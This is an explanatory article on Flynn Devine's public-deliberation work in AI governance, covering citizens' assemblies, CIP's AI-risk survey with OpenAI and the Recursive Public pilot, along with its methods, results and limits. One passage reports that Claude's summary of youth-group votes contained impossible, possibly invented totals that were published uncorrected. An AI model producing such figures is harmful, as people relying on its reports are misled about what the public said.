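# Flynn Devine on public deliberation and public input into AI governance

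## From citizens' assemblies to a public survey on AI risks

Flynn Devine organises public deliberation, in which people discuss and weigh information and reasons before reaching a judgment or decision. Since 2023 he has tried to bring this practice into AI governance, the setting of rules for AI and the companies that build it. AI companies decide many questions that affect the public, such as which risks to test for before releasing a model, but the people affected rarely have a formal say. Devine works on how they could have one. Nearly all of his work has several authors, and few sources record what he has said individually.

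His background is in citizens' assemblies, in which a group of residents studies an issue and makes recommendations. In a 2023 grant proposal, the Taiwanese civic community vTaiwan and the London policy institute Chatham House named these assemblies as his speciality and noted "a recent shift to online deliberation and participation". He was on the founding team of the Global Assembly, which took a declaration by citizens of many countries to COP26, the 2021 United Nations climate summit. By December 2023 he was at the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit that looks for ways to give the public influence over new technologies. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), which he co-wrote with Konya, Turan and colleagues, gives that affiliation. The 2025 conference version of *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which he co-wrote with Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, lists him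 at Boundary Object Studio. No later affiliation or publication turned up, so his present work is unclear.

### Citizens' assemblies and the Global Assembly

Organisers of a citizens' assembly usually choose its members by lottery, so that the group matches the population in traits such as age, income and place of residence. Members then receive balanced information, question witnesses and talk at length with people unlike themselves. Many assemblies pay them for their time. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, a notice for an event in November 2026, describes a recent assembly on AI in Snohomish County, Washington State. The county asked 40 randomly selected residents how its local government should use AI. They met over three weekends, put in more than 1,000 hours in total, or about 25 each, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations.

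The Global Assembly tried to do this for the whole world. Its organisers drew 100 points on the globe by lottery. A community organisation near each point then recruited four to six candidates, and a second lottery picked one candidate per point, so that the members together would resemble the world's population in age, gender, education and attitude to climate change. The assembly's own summary, which credits Devine among its writers, reports that 99 people joined and 98 stayed to the end (Global Assembly, 2022). They met online for 68 hours between October and December 2021, mostly in groups of four to six with a trained facilitator. They discussed how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis "in a fair and effective way". They voted on a declaration clause by clause, presented it on the first day of COP26, and ratified a final version in December.

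The grant proposal calls this "the world's first ever global citizens' assembly". *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023), an academic evaluation, also describes it as a world first, though Curato had chaired one of the project's advisory committees. The Global Assembly's website names only one comparable project, the earlier World Wide Views, which involved citizens around the climate summits in Copenhagen and Paris. It is therefore safer to claim only that no one seems to have convened a single assembly by worldwide lottery before.

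Curato and colleagues were more critical of the discussions, in which they found a narrow range of views even though members came from very different backgrounds. Hardly anyone challenged economic growth or doubted that climate change is real. Many members treated the sessions as a class, with facilitators as teachers and recorded expert talks as the lesson, so they learned more than they deliberated. The assembly also struggled to influence the COP26 negotiations, where it had no formal role. The organisers had fixed the agenda in advance, and the evaluators recommended, among other changes, that future global assemblies give people some say over it.

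Cost is another limit. The project received about $970,000 in 2021, or nearly $10,000 for each seat, although the money also paid for smaller local assemblies and an arts programme. An organiser who wants to involve thousands of people, or to ask them again a few months later, needs a cheaper method.

### Wiki-surveys, vTaiwan and OpenAI's call for proposals

A cheaper tool is the wiki-survey, an online survey in which participants vote on statements and add their own for others to vote on. The organisers write the first statements, called seed statements, so that the earliest participants have something to vote on. After that, the content depends partly on who takes part and what they write. On Polis, a widely used wiki-survey tool, people agree, disagree or pass on one statement at a time, and the software groups them by how they voted. Organisers can then look for statements that have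 support in every group.

vTaiwan, begun in 2014, built a method of consultation around such tools. It combines online discussion with meetings of stakeholders to inform law-making in Taiwan. In the sequence that vTaiwan and Chatham House describe, a steering group forms, invites experts and interested parties, and prepares background material; participants then vote and comment on Polis, and the organisers report the points of consensus along with majority and minority views. The best-known case is the regulation of Uber, the ride-hailing company. The proposal credits vTaiwan with a significant role in hosting that discussion and with influence on the reform that followed. This is the applicants' own account, and one of them was a long-term vTaiwan contributor. Still, it explains the method's appeal to people working on AI, another fast-moving technology for which lawmakers had few settled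 rules.

In May 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a grant programme called Democratic Inputs to AI. It offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow, but did not commit to following the results. Applicants could choose a question from OpenAI's list or write their own, provided the answer could affect real decisions. One listed question was whether an AI system's responses on matters such as women's rights should vary with the user's location or culture. OpenAI also asked applicants how they would select participants, moderate comments and combine views, and what they expected the main weaknesses of their approach to be. Devine's team, from vTaiwan and Chatham House, won support for a pilot called the Recursive Public.

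### What 1,000 Americans wanted from AI safety

Separately from the grants, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) ran a study with OpenAI in June 2023. Luciano's *Collective intelligence and AI governance* describes a webinar that November in which Devine presented the study alongside his own pilot. He may have had little or no part in the study itself. *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), CIP's report on the results, lists no individual authors, and Devine is not among the people named in its acknowledgements.

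The study was one of a series of pilots that CIP called Alignment Assemblies; others involved Taiwan's digital ministry and the AI company Anthropic. As a "committed audience", OpenAI agreed to attend a roundtable with participants and to consider and respond to the findings. CIP recruited 1,000 people and reports that their age, gender, income and region matched the US census. It told them in advance that the process would inform decisions at leading AI companies. Over two weeks, they voted on ways to complete a sentence about "making AI safe for the public" that broke off at "I want to make sure…", and they could add their own.

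CIP expected to use the answers to choose evaluations, which are tests of how AI models behave. With that in mind, it wrote 92 seed statements about the nature of possible harms, who might suffer them, and who should measure and reduce them. Participants added 44 more that passed moderation, bringing the total to 136.

The voting took place on All Our Ideas, a wiki-survey platform run by the Citizens Foundation. Unlike Polis, it shows voters two statements side by side, and they choose the one they prefer. The platform uses these choices to compute a priority score for each statement. The table paraphrases the five highest-scoring and five lowest-scoring statements.

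| Statement: "I want to make sure…" | Priority score |
|---|---|
| People fully understand AI and do not over-rely on what they don't understand | 67 |
| There is enough regulation to keep AI a positive for society | 66 |
| Controls check facts, detect hate speech and planned violence, and block harmful answers | 64 |
| AI helps people and does not hurt them | 64 |
| No one uses AI for subversive ends, and its developers are open about how it works | 63 |
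| People do not become overly attached to chatbots as partners or friends | 37 |
| The model repeats what its user will agree with (probably a slip for "does not just repeat") | 37 |
| AI models, being dangerous, face regulation like that of nuclear weapons | 35 |
| AI systems are as free to speak as people are | 33 |
| Regulations and disclaimers go, and AI can "run wild" | 20 |

CIP explains the score only as a ratio of wins to losses, but the numbers make sense as percentages. All Our Ideas has defined its score as the estimated chance, from 0 to 100, that a statement beats another drawn at random from the pool. A score of 67 therefore means that the statement would win about two contests in three, not that 67 percent of participants agreed with it. The scores cannot be literal ratios, because even the least popular statement would then have won 20 times as often as it lost, which is impossible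 when every win for one statement is a loss for another.

CIP drew four findings from the votes: people want regulation and reject a "Wild West"; they care more about good governance than about any specific risk; they want to avoid overreliance on technology they do not understand; and they worry about misuse. The second finding came from sorting the statements into 15 categories and averaging the scores in each. The top three categories were oversight, understanding and governance, which all concern how society handles risks. Misuse came fourth, the highest of the categories that name a type of harm. "Non-interference", the worry that regulation would be too heavy, came last.

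All of the top five statements came from participants, who had written only about a third of the pool. If authorship made no difference, the chance of that would be roughly 3 in 1,000. The Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) takes this to show that the public expanded the experts' agenda rather than just approving it. Low vote counts may explain part of the result, because statements added late to a wiki-survey appear in fewer comparisons, and scores based on few votes vary more. CIP's report gives no vote counts or margins of error for individual statements, so it is hard to tell how much this matters. Still, CIP set out to find things to test and came back with demands that no test of a model could meet, so it changed its recommendations.

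### How far the findings hold

The survey's wording limited the answers people could give. A question about "making AI safe for the public" assumes that someone will build AI and that it can be made safe. Moderation limited the answers further. Besides duplicates, nonsense and hateful remarks, CIP removed statements it "could not action on", and the example it gives is a participant's view that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". That view answered the question, and others might have voted for it, though CIP had a practical reason to remove it because OpenAI was very unlikely to act on it. The study therefore cannot show how many Americans would rather not have AI, and its ranking describes people's priorities on the assumption that AI will be built.

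Pairwise voting also gives only limited support to the claim that participants "categorically reject" the Wild West, because it records only which of two statements a person prefers. A vote looks the same whether the person dislikes both statements or strongly supports both. A low score is therefore weak evidence of rejection. For example, people may well worry about attachment to chatbots, the subject of another low-scoring statement, and still think nearly everything else more urgent. The plea to let AI "run wild" was also at a disadvantage because it fits poorly as the ending of a sentence about safety. Its score of 20 is so far below the rest that some real dislike seems likely. But the third-lowest statement asked for the strictest regulation of all, modeled on that of nuclear weapons, and CIP's discussion of the first finding omits it. The votes suggest that participants wanted regulation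 in general, but leave open how much and what kind.

The preference for governance over specific risks should be interpreted with similar care. Participants never compared the categories, which CIP created to analyse the results. Two of the top three contained only five statements each. The category sizes also add up to 166, although there were only 136 statements, so some were apparently counted more than once. A broad aim such as sufficient regulation also has an advantage over a particular harm, because few people object to it and it seems to cover the harm as well. Luciano suggests another explanation: people distrust the way private companies govern AI, so they talk about process before concrete dangers. That is plausible, but the survey did not ask about trust.

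Overreliance has the weakest support in the voting. The top statement combines a concern about dependence on AI with a demand that people understand it, and there is no way to know which of the two voters chose it for. The category closest to overreliance, the effect of AI on people's thinking, ranked twelfth of the 15.

Most of what CIP reports about overreliance comes from the roundtable, where six participants talked with OpenAI. They had volunteered, and CIP picked them after short conversations with the first few to respond. One compared AI with satellite navigation, which had weakened people's habit of memorising routes, and feared the same for independent thought: "I see myself falling into that same trap." Another worried that AI would come to make better decisions than people, and that they would lose control over their lives as governments and others relied on it. These are considered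 views from people who used the technology, but six volunteers cannot represent a country. The roundtable was also the only part of the process that involved discussion. The other 994 or so participants worked through pairs of statements alone, so the study was more a survey of priorities than a deliberation, despite the word "assembly" in the name of the series.

### Recommendations and OpenAI's response

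CIP made six recommendations, most of them to AI companies. It said companies should monitor the effects of their models after release and share data with outside researchers and governments on how people use them, such as the percentage of use for each kind of task. It also said companies and independent researchers should develop evaluations for overreliance. One such test would compare how often users accept the same false statement from a language model and from a human source. Companies should also show that they enforce their own rules of use, perhaps by publishing totals of violations and penalties, as YouTube does. The fifth recommendation was to explain in plain language how chatbots work. One roundtable member had believed he could teach a chatbot lasting traits by talking to it, and learned only in the meeting that this was generally not so.

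CIP's last recommendation was that companies, governments and civil society create ongoing forums for public input. It wanted each forum to bring together the people closest to the question, such as local residents advising on AI in local services. It also said this input must connect to actual decisions. CIP gathered comments on the six proposals at the roundtable, but participants did not vote on any of them.

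In a two-paragraph response printed in the same report, OpenAI said it had attended the roundtable and sent the poll to some ChatGPT users. CIP does not say whether their votes were included in the results. OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed "more thorough evaluation" and pointed to its earlier discussion of the problem in the GPT-4 documentation. It mentioned existing work on AI literacy, its network of outside testers and the ten teams in its grant programme, and said it was committed to research and partnerships in line with the recommendations. It did not promise a particular evaluation or set a date for one, and it did not address the request to show that it enforces its usage policies.

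OpenAI's reply met the terms it had accepted, which were to consider the findings and respond. The Collective Intelligence Project had hoped for more. It wrote in *Alignment Assemblies*, the web page that introduces the series, that the results "will be used to inform model evaluations and release criteria", as well as technical standards and regulation. OpenAI did not commit in its reply to using them in that way.

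## The argument for linking deliberations in a continuing chain

The Collective Intelligence Project ended its study by calling for ongoing forums, and Devine's team was designing one at about the same time. In their mid-2023 grant proposal, vTaiwan and Chatham House described an international consultation on AI with no fixed end date. vTaiwan's deliberations had normally ended with a formal moment of consensus, but here the organisers would publish periodic "snapshots" of opinion and return them to participants, who could revise their views or raise new questions. They planned two snapshots, for October and November 2023.

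Devine made this argument in his webinar talk that November. Luciano, who attended, quotes him calling for "participatory practices in AI that can move at the same pace as technology" and social norms, and adapt so that their results stay relevant and powerful. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023), the report on the pilot, contains the fullest version of the argument.

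### Two meanings of "recursive"

The team took the term "recursive public" from *Two Bits* (Kelty, 2008), an anthropologist's study of the people who make free software, which anyone may copy and change. Kelty defines a recursive public as a group that maintains, and can alter, the technical and legal means by which it exists as a group. For example, programmers who disagree about how the internet should work can write software and licences that make it work differently. Such a public is also independent of governments and companies and acts as a check on them, although Kelty grants that it is never fully independent.

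The grant proposal quotes only the part of this definition about collectives "capable of speaking to existing forms of power" by building working alternatives, and replaces the words about independence with an ellipsis. The applicants may just have wanted a shorter quotation, but independence was a delicate matter because they hoped OpenAI would fund the project and listen to its results.

By the time of the report, "recursion" had come to mean feeding the results of deliberations and decisions in many communities into one another, which is closer to ordinary feedback. In programming, a recursive procedure is defined in terms of itself and has a stopping point. For example, the factorial of 3 is 3 times the factorial of 2, which is 2 times the factorial of 1, where the procedure stops. Kelty distinguishes this kind of recursion from simple repetition. The team, however, wanted a process that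 would keep going.

A chain of deliberations would not necessarily fulfil Kelty's idea, since people could pass results around it for years without any control over the platform, the moderation rules or the choice of who receives the results. Devine and colleagues come closest to Kelty's idea when they suggest publishing their methods and technical details so that others can criticise and improve them.

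### The four parts of recursion and the four requirements

Devine and colleagues complain that existing deliberations tend to be "monolithic". Each of their four parts of recursion loosens one of the usual restrictions.

| Usual restriction | Part of recursion | Intended benefit |
|---|---|---|
| One issue | Issues surface as they arise | The agenda keeps up with new problems |
| One group | Chains of connected processes | Very large numbers of people can contribute |
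| One period | Conversations without a fixed end | Earlier conclusions stay up to date |
| One output, usually for a government | Several outputs for several audiences | Policymakers, developers and users each get something they can use |

Suppose a group of nurses raises a worry about chatbots that give medical advice. The organisers send a summary of the nurses' discussion to a group of patients, who disagree with part of it. The organisers then ask a third group to discuss that disagreement. They send a technical version of the results to developers and a plain one to the public, and go back to the nurses when new models come out.

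Recursion is one of four requirements the team set for democratic governance of AI. Another is multi-stakeholder participation, which means involving many kinds of people, including representative samples of the population, government officials, developers, civil society and the communities most affected. Participants must also have agenda-setting power, which means they help decide which questions come first. This is a change from the grant proposal, in which the team planned to begin with a question from OpenAI's list. The remaining requirement is scalable technology, by which the team chiefly means AI summaries that carry the main points of one conversation into the next.

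Their argument rests on four premises:

1. AI changes so quickly that the results of a one-off consultation soon go out of date.
2. The groups that AI affects have different priorities, so no single group should set the agenda for the rest.
3. Ordinary deliberations take one issue, one group, one period and one output.
4. AI summaries can carry results between groups on a scale that people could not manage by hand.

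The team concludes that legitimate governance of AI "most likely requires an ongoing process", with AI helping to connect its parts.

### Speed and stability

Many rules about AI depend on facts that change. A list of dangers to test for before release may be of little use two generations of models later. But the team first planned to begin with the question of whether a chatbot's answers on women's rights should vary from place to place. That question is mostly about values, and a new model does little to change the reasons on either side.

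People also rely on some commitments because they are hard to reopen. Many constitutions are harder to amend than ordinary laws, partly to stop each new majority from rewriting basic rights. If a consultation never closes, whoever lost the last round has a reason to wait for the next one, and a company can put off acting until opinion settles.

Snapshots are a partial answer, since each records a position that someone could act on. The team did not explain how long a snapshot should stand or what kind of change would justify revisiting it. Reviewing technical advice often and basic principles rarely would make sense, but that requires a rule for telling them apart.

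### Who takes part

Devine and colleagues suggest that technical experts may care most about the safety of the most advanced models, defence officials about their use by hostile actors, and civil society groups about particular applications such as facial recognition. These are illustrations rather than data, but few people would dispute that these groups have different priorities.

The authority of the results is less clear when participants choose themselves. In the grant proposal, the team preferred communities with experience of deliberation to a representative sample, because newcomers often lack the skills to take part effectively in a short project. The reason is practical, but the choice favours people who already like such exercises, and citizens' assemblies regularly manage with newcomers by giving them more time and support.

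The team defends its choice with a standard from vTaiwan that it calls "voices in the room", under which a process gains legitimacy by including the main parties with a stake in the question. For Uber, those were Uber drivers, taxi drivers, passengers and policymakers. The standard has some merit, because a lottery of a few dozen residents could easily produce a group without any taxi drivers, which would make its discussion worse.

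The standard is harder to apply to AI, where the list of interested parties has no obvious limit and whoever draws it up has considerable power. If 70 percent of volunteers agree with a statement, that suggests people with various interests can accept it, but it does not show that 70 percent of any wider public would. This mattered less in Taiwan because an elected parliament normally made the final decision and supplied the mandate that volunteers could not. Devine and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot had no such final step. They want a full version to include representative samples among its groups, and a chain that used one to check the volunteers' proposals would answer much of the objection.

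### Assemblies that already run continuously

The complaint about monolithic deliberations was already too sweeping in 2023. Since 2019, the parliament of East Belgium, Belgium's small German-speaking community, has had a permanent Citizens' Council. Its 24 members have all served in an earlier assembly, as Carnegie UK (2026) explains. They choose a topic, convene a new assembly, chosen by lottery, to study it, and monitor what politicians do with the recommendations. The recommendations are not binding, but parliament must debate them twice within a year. One case looks much like the team's chain of processes. An assembly proposed a partial ban on smartphones in schools in 2022, and a later group argued for a total ban, which took effect in 2025.

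Paris has had a permanent assembly of 100 residents since 2021. In July 2024 the city council passed a bill on homelessness that assembly members had written with politicians and officials. The drafters turned 43 initial ideas into 20 measures over three joint meetings, according to Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues in *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, a 2025 essay collection.

The next group of Parisians chose the city's system of public participation as its topic. In their draft resolution, the Assemblée citoyenne de Paris's *De nouveaux pouvoirs pour décider des Parisiennes et Parisiens* (2025), members called this "the mandate of all mandates" and proposed 20 measures, including wider use of lotteries and a broader right for participants to learn what became of their proposals. The council adopted the resolution that year, according to *Paris*, Mehr Demokratie's overview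 of the assembly's development. This comes close to recursion in Kelty's sense, because members were redesigning the system through which they took part, although they depended on the city for their existence and on its council for the final vote.

Canada offers an example closer in subject, with three linked assemblies that considered how to regulate online platforms between 2020 and 2022. The first took up harmful content and the second disinformation. The third brought back members of both to review the earlier recommendations and those of an expert commission, and it unanimously endorsed 43 recommendations of its own. Returning members linked the Canadian assemblies, and a council of former members links those in East Belgium, so deliberations can be connected in a chain without AI.

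The team's remaining complaint is that each of these systems serves a single city, region or country and handles only a few topics at a time. Devine and colleagues wanted many groups working in parallel across borders. They also hoped to automate the links, with software that would detect a new agenda item and immediately suggest questions for a narrower deliberation on it.

East Belgium's experience suggests that a faster chain might only produce recommendations faster than anyone can deal with them. *The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original plan was to hold one to three assemblies a year. Parliament later settled on about one, because staff and council members had too much work following up several sets of recommendations at once. AI could speed up the summarising, but ministers, officials and citizens would still have to meet and argue over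 each proposal.

### What gets lost between groups

Every summary leaves something out, and in a long chain later groups may work from summaries of summaries. If, hypothetically, each summary kept 90 percent of the distinct positions and nothing restored the rest, about 59 percent would remain after five summaries. The losses would probably be uneven. If a minority's position had only a 70 percent chance of surviving each summary, also a hypothetical figure, its chance of surviving all five would be about 17 percent.

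Some evidence suggests that minorities do fare worse. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected written opinions from 3,000 people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions, and tested 18 language models on summarising them. The models systematically under-represented minority views. However, another model, trained on human ratings, scored the summaries, and its scores correlated with people's judgments at only about 0.48, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

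Summarising in a chain, where each summary is based on the last, can add distortion. In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019) had online workers shorten 16 medical abstracts in five steps, from about 2,000 characters to 64. Each worker saw only the previous summary, while a comparison group shortened the original directly. At the same length, summaries from the chain conveyed the study's conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often than direct ones. But good intermediate summaries removed noise and led to less distortion than summarising the original directly. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mainly tested repeated translation out of English and back, found that language models also accumulate distortion over successive rounds, though stricter prompts and less random output reduced it.

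New people join a chain of deliberations at each stage and can restore what a summary omitted, a protection these experiments lacked. On Polis, they can write the missing statement themselves. However, they can only restore arguments that occur to them, and a small minority's arguments may not. Devine and colleagues also wanted the original participants to check each summary for accuracy, and wanted to publish an explanation of the tools and methods used to produce it.

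More recent proposals include stronger safeguards. In Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, published in August 2026, Beth Simone Noveck argues that AI summaries of public input should be faithful, preserve disagreement and connect clearly to decisions. Readers should be able to trace the summaries to the evidence, and the people they represent should be able to contest them. In a chain, a later group could then check a summary against the original statements and votes. Contesting a summary is more difficult, because a second group may have spent weeks discussing the faulty version by the time the first group objects. Someone would have to tell the second group and perhaps reopen its conclusions. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) doubts that democratic institutions yet have the capacity to govern this kind of deliberation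 well.

### The case against a formal role for language models

Some critics would keep language models out of formal democratic decisions even if their summaries were accurate. They argue that parts of the democratic process have value apart from the result. When citizens or their representatives listen to an opponent and weigh the argument, they treat that person as an equal, and some of this is lost if they rely on a model's summary instead. The critics also argue that people who disagree deeply and have unequal power need a procedure whose fairness they can check. Anyone can recount votes, but it is much harder to find out why a model merged two arguments or dropped a third. On this view, models can still be useful outside formal decisions, for instance in helping people find information, organise and hold leaders to account.

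The objection applies more to some uses of the team's method than to others. When a summary helps patients understand what nurses said, the patients still weigh it themselves. The objection is stronger when a company treats the summary as the public's verdict and acts on it. One could reply that human rapporteurs also select and distort, and that nobody has time to read thousands of comments. Those are good reasons for using models to sort and search the comments, but weaker reasons for relying on their summaries to determine what the public wants.

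Devine and colleagues expected summaries written by people to remain essential in the near term, because regulators trust them, and AI to do more of the work as trust in it grew. Greater trust would not answer the critics, who object to letting AI weigh arguments at all.

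## The Recursive Public pilot: method and results

The team piloted its method in the second half of 2023, with help from the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation based in Britain and the United States. The team held two kinds of consultation. In the agenda-setting exercise, an international group that anyone could join voted on priorities for developing and deploying AI. In the deep dive, a group of young people and a group in Taiwan each considered one contested question: what principles should AI follow on topics that involve both human rights and local differences in law or culture, such as women's rights and LGBTQ rights, and should its answers change from place to place?

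The team picked the deep-dive question from OpenAI's list when it applied for the grant, before anyone had voted on an agenda. The pilot therefore did not test whether one group could set another's topic, even though the design called for divisive issues from the agenda-setting exercise to move on to a deep dive.

### Who took part

Devine and colleagues count 1,067 participants, with 528 in the international group, 327 in the youth group and 212 in Taiwan. They spent no money on recruitment. They recruited the international group through a website, social media, direct emails and newsletters such as those of the Democracy Network and Effective Altruism London. The youth group came from a global network at Chatham House, and vTaiwan drew on its own contacts and approached people with a stake in the question.

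Members of the international group came from 52 countries, but 52 percent were from the UK. About 65 percent were men, and 52 percent worked in or around AI. vTaiwan and Chatham House said on the sign-up form that the deliberations would be in English, which probably narrowed the range of participants further. Devine's team concluded that "a significant proportion of the general public" wants to take part in AI governance. A sample of volunteers cannot support that conclusion, because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation and ignored it. The team has better evidence for a narrower claim, that nearly half of those who joined did not work in or around AI.

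The number of active participants is also unclear. The team says it engaged more than 1,000 people, but also that "700+" took part in the digital consultations. Some people may have signed up and never voted. The six agenda-setting statements that the report covers in detail drew only 46 to 87 votes each, not counting passes, from a group of 528. The counts could be this low even if everyone voted, since few people would work through all 389 statements.

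### How Polis and Talk to the City sort opinions

One of the statements was that the governance of AI should consider AI's energy demands and physical infrastructure. On Polis, 68 people agreed and five disagreed. Polis stores votes in a grid, with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and doesn't use the statements' wording. It looks for patterns in the votes, such as people who agree with one statement usually disagreeing with another, and uses the strongest patterns to place everyone on a map, with people who voted alike close together. A procedure called k-means then divides the people on the map into groups. It starts with a few provisional centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

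Most of the agenda-setting statements drew lopsided votes, such as 68 to five, which do little to separate people. The map showed no very distinct groups. The team therefore added Talk to the City, a tool from the AI Objectives Institute that sorts ideas by their meaning.

Talk to the City uses a language model to extract the main argument from the text of each statement, then turns that argument into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Arguments with similar meanings get similar numbers. The energy statement is therefore close to others about electronic waste and environmental risk assessments, even if different people voted for them. Other software divides the arguments into clusters, and a language model drafts a label and summary for each cluster.

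Analysts had to revise some of the tool's cluster labels. The tool labelled one cluster "AI and Environmental Sustainability" and another "AI in Environmental Sustainability and Conservation". Analysts worked out that one was mainly about the environmental harm AI itself causes and the other about using AI to protect nature, so they renamed them "Conservationism" and "Techno-environmentalism". The team acknowledges that another analyst could reasonably have described the clusters differently.

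### What the international group agreed on

The team defined "firm consensus" as at least 70 percent agreement with a statement. Of the 389 agenda-setting statements, 307 reached that level and 171 reached 90 percent. People voted 83 to 4 to involve civil society, academia, industry and the open-source community in global AI regulation, and 75 to 6 for laws to make the use of AI transparent. They also voted 42 to 4 for "less discussion on how to moralise AI". The team presented this last result as support for pragmatic action on democratisation, although the statement does not mention democracy.

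Participants tended to reject a world government or a single global agency for AI, but they supported a permanent global forum on AI regulation. In a presentation at an event recorded in OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023), the team said the pursuit of superintelligence and a focus on existential risk were more divisive.

The cluster map is less useful for finding disagreement because it leaves out the most evenly contested statements. Before drawing it, the team kept only the 250 statements that had more than five votes and on which more than 75 percent of voters gave the same answer. Devine and colleagues describe the clusters on geopolitics, international governance, and democratisation and security as "notably more divisive", but even there every statement had a large majority on one side.

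The exercise also had trouble producing an agenda, because a policymaker with 307 agreed statements still has to decide which to address first. People using Polis say whether they agree with a statement, so they can approve of hundreds without indicating which matter most. The Collective Intelligence Project's survey had the opposite weakness. It ranked statements but didn't show how many people supported each.

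### The youth group's deep dive

The youth group voted for two days. The team gave the results to Claude, Anthropic's language model, which sorted the statements into themes and chose four to illustrate the group's divisions. The percentages below leave out people who passed.

| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Larger side |
|---|---|---|---|
| In very religious countries, AI tools should reflect those traditions in their answers | 144 | 106 | 58% agree |
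| ChatGPT should answer differently on women's rights depending on the country | 55 | 207 | 79% disagree |
| ChatGPT should follow a country's laws even if the country does not respect human rights | 74 | 195 | 72% disagree |
| AI should not make decisions where there is an ethical dilemma | 102 | 36 | 74% agree |

Only the statement about religious countries split the group at all evenly. The human analysts reported that around half the participants favoured universal principles and around half favoured local adaptation. The votes suggest, more specifically, that many of the young people accepted local variation in matters of tradition but rejected it where it would weaken rights. Four statements are not enough to establish this, and "reflect those traditions" could mean anything from a polite tone to religious censorship. Still, that distinction would be more useful to a developer than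 a report of an even split.

The team counted only two statements in this group as firm consensus. Its definition covers agreement but not rejection, so a vote of 207 to 55 against different answers on women's rights does not qualify. For the agenda-setting map, the team had counted large majorities either for or against a statement. Under that rule, this group might have had more than two consensus statements, although the exact number would depend on how many people passed.

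The totals in Claude's summary are wrong on any obvious reading.

| Theme | Statements | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI should follow universal principles | 25 | 281 | 86 |
| AI should adapt to local context | 17 | 255 | 104 |
| AI should be carefully regulated | 12 | 186 | 13 |

The disagreements add up to 203, but the statement on women's rights alone drew 207, so the figures cannot be sums of votes. They cannot be averages per statement either, because 281 and 86 add up to 367 and the group had only 327 members. Claude may have added incorrectly or invented the figures. The team found "strong alignment" between the human and AI summaries, which may be fair for the general themes, but it published the totals without explaining or correcting them.

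The number of statements varies too. The team gives 51 in its conclusions and 59 in its account of the deep dive, where it says 54 received at least ten votes. Claude's three themes also contain 54 statements. The discrepancy hardly affects the consensus rate, which is about 4 percent with 51 statements and 3 percent with 59, but it makes the results harder to check.

Turan and McKenzie (2024), in *How can AI be used to inform policymaking?*, recommend that AI summaries link to their source material. Such links would have exposed the error in Claude's totals. Participants checking the summary would have been less likely to notice the error, since each knew only their own votes.

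### The meeting in Taiwan

vTaiwan spent longer preparing the same question. Its organisers found it very abstract, so they interviewed academics, discussed it at weekly meetups and wrote background material. They then put 30 seed statements on Polis. By the time of a public meeting on 24 September 2023, 188 people had cast more than 4,500 votes and added 45 statements, according to vTaiwan's *9/24 逐字稿整理*, the transcript of the meeting. That is about 24 votes per person on a list that grew to 75 statements.

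About 40 people joined the meeting in person or online. They included a legislator, civil servants, someone who used language models in medical work, and members of groups for indigenous students, marriage migrants and LGBTQ people. The hosts organised the discussion around data and privacy, bias and discrimination, and localisation. They also showed statements that had divided people in the online vote.

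The most divisive of the 75 statements concerned a comedian who asks an AI model for a joke about LGBTQ people. One participant had voted against making the model refuse, because a researcher studying prejudice might make the same request, but wanted the model to add a warning. A member of the indigenous students' group feared that a comedian's audience would mistake stereotypes for facts. An academic pointed out that good political satire often looks offensive. Participants had voted for or against the statement, and the discussion then brought out a compromise and the reasons behind it.

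On Polis, 32 percent of voters had passed rather than take a side on whether a chatbot in China should exclude politically sensitive keywords. At the meeting, one participant explained that she had passed on many statements because her answer depended on conditions, and another said the issues were too complex for a few words. Three months later, in *Exploring Generative AI in vTaiwan*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2023) suggested letting people write at greater length and having an AI tool extract short statements from each text for the writer to approve.

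Devine and colleagues report that most people at the meeting wanted new rules on data and privacy, did not want AI companies to decide what counts as biased, and thought users should be able to switch the output. Participants disagreed about the limits of data use, who should have the final say on bias, and whether models should localise their answers at all. The finding about switching looks overstated, because in the transcript one participant proposes letting users choose a localised version, but nobody votes on it. Others may have supported the idea in the online notes.

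After the meeting, another 36 people joined the online discussion. This was the closest the pilot came to recursion, because the online votes shaped the meeting and more online opinions followed it. The team does not say whether the newcomers considered the meeting's conclusions.

### Does agreement fall as questions narrow?

The team thought that its results matched other work in which the public agrees on broad questions about AI but divides over narrower decisions. The totals seem to fit:

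| | International group | Taiwan group | Youth group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Priorities for AI | Rights and local culture | Rights and local culture |
| Statements | 389 | 75 | 51 |
| At least 70% agreement | 307 (79%) | 43 (57%) | 2 (4%) |
| At least 90% agreement | 171 (44%) | 2 (3%) | 0 |

The difference between the two deep dives is a problem for this reading. Both groups considered the same question, yet firm consensus was about 15 times as common in Taiwan as in the youth group, so something other than the question must have mattered. The youth group was international and voted for only two days, while the Taiwanese participants mostly shared a country and its laws. The statements also differed, and those with the most agreement in Taiwan included general principles, such as keeping AI neutral and open and protecting privacy. A list with many such principles will produce plenty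 of consensus whatever the question.

The drop from 79 percent to 4 percent does not measure the effect of narrowing the question, because no group answered both the broad question and the narrow one. The results within Taiwan support the team better, since the same people agreed on general principles and divided most sharply over a specific request for a joke. A proper test would ask one group to vote on a principle and then on several cases that apply it.

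### An unfinished chain without a decision

vTaiwan and Chatham House had planned two linked snapshots, which would have let them map how consensus changed over time. The pilot instead consisted mostly of separate consultations, and only the Taiwan group had a second, face-to-face stage. Devine and colleagues say they would need a longer period to "truly test" how one process can feed into another. In 2024 Colleen McKenzie of the AI Objectives Institute said that the software, Talk to the City, did not yet have the "recursive loop" that the team had described.

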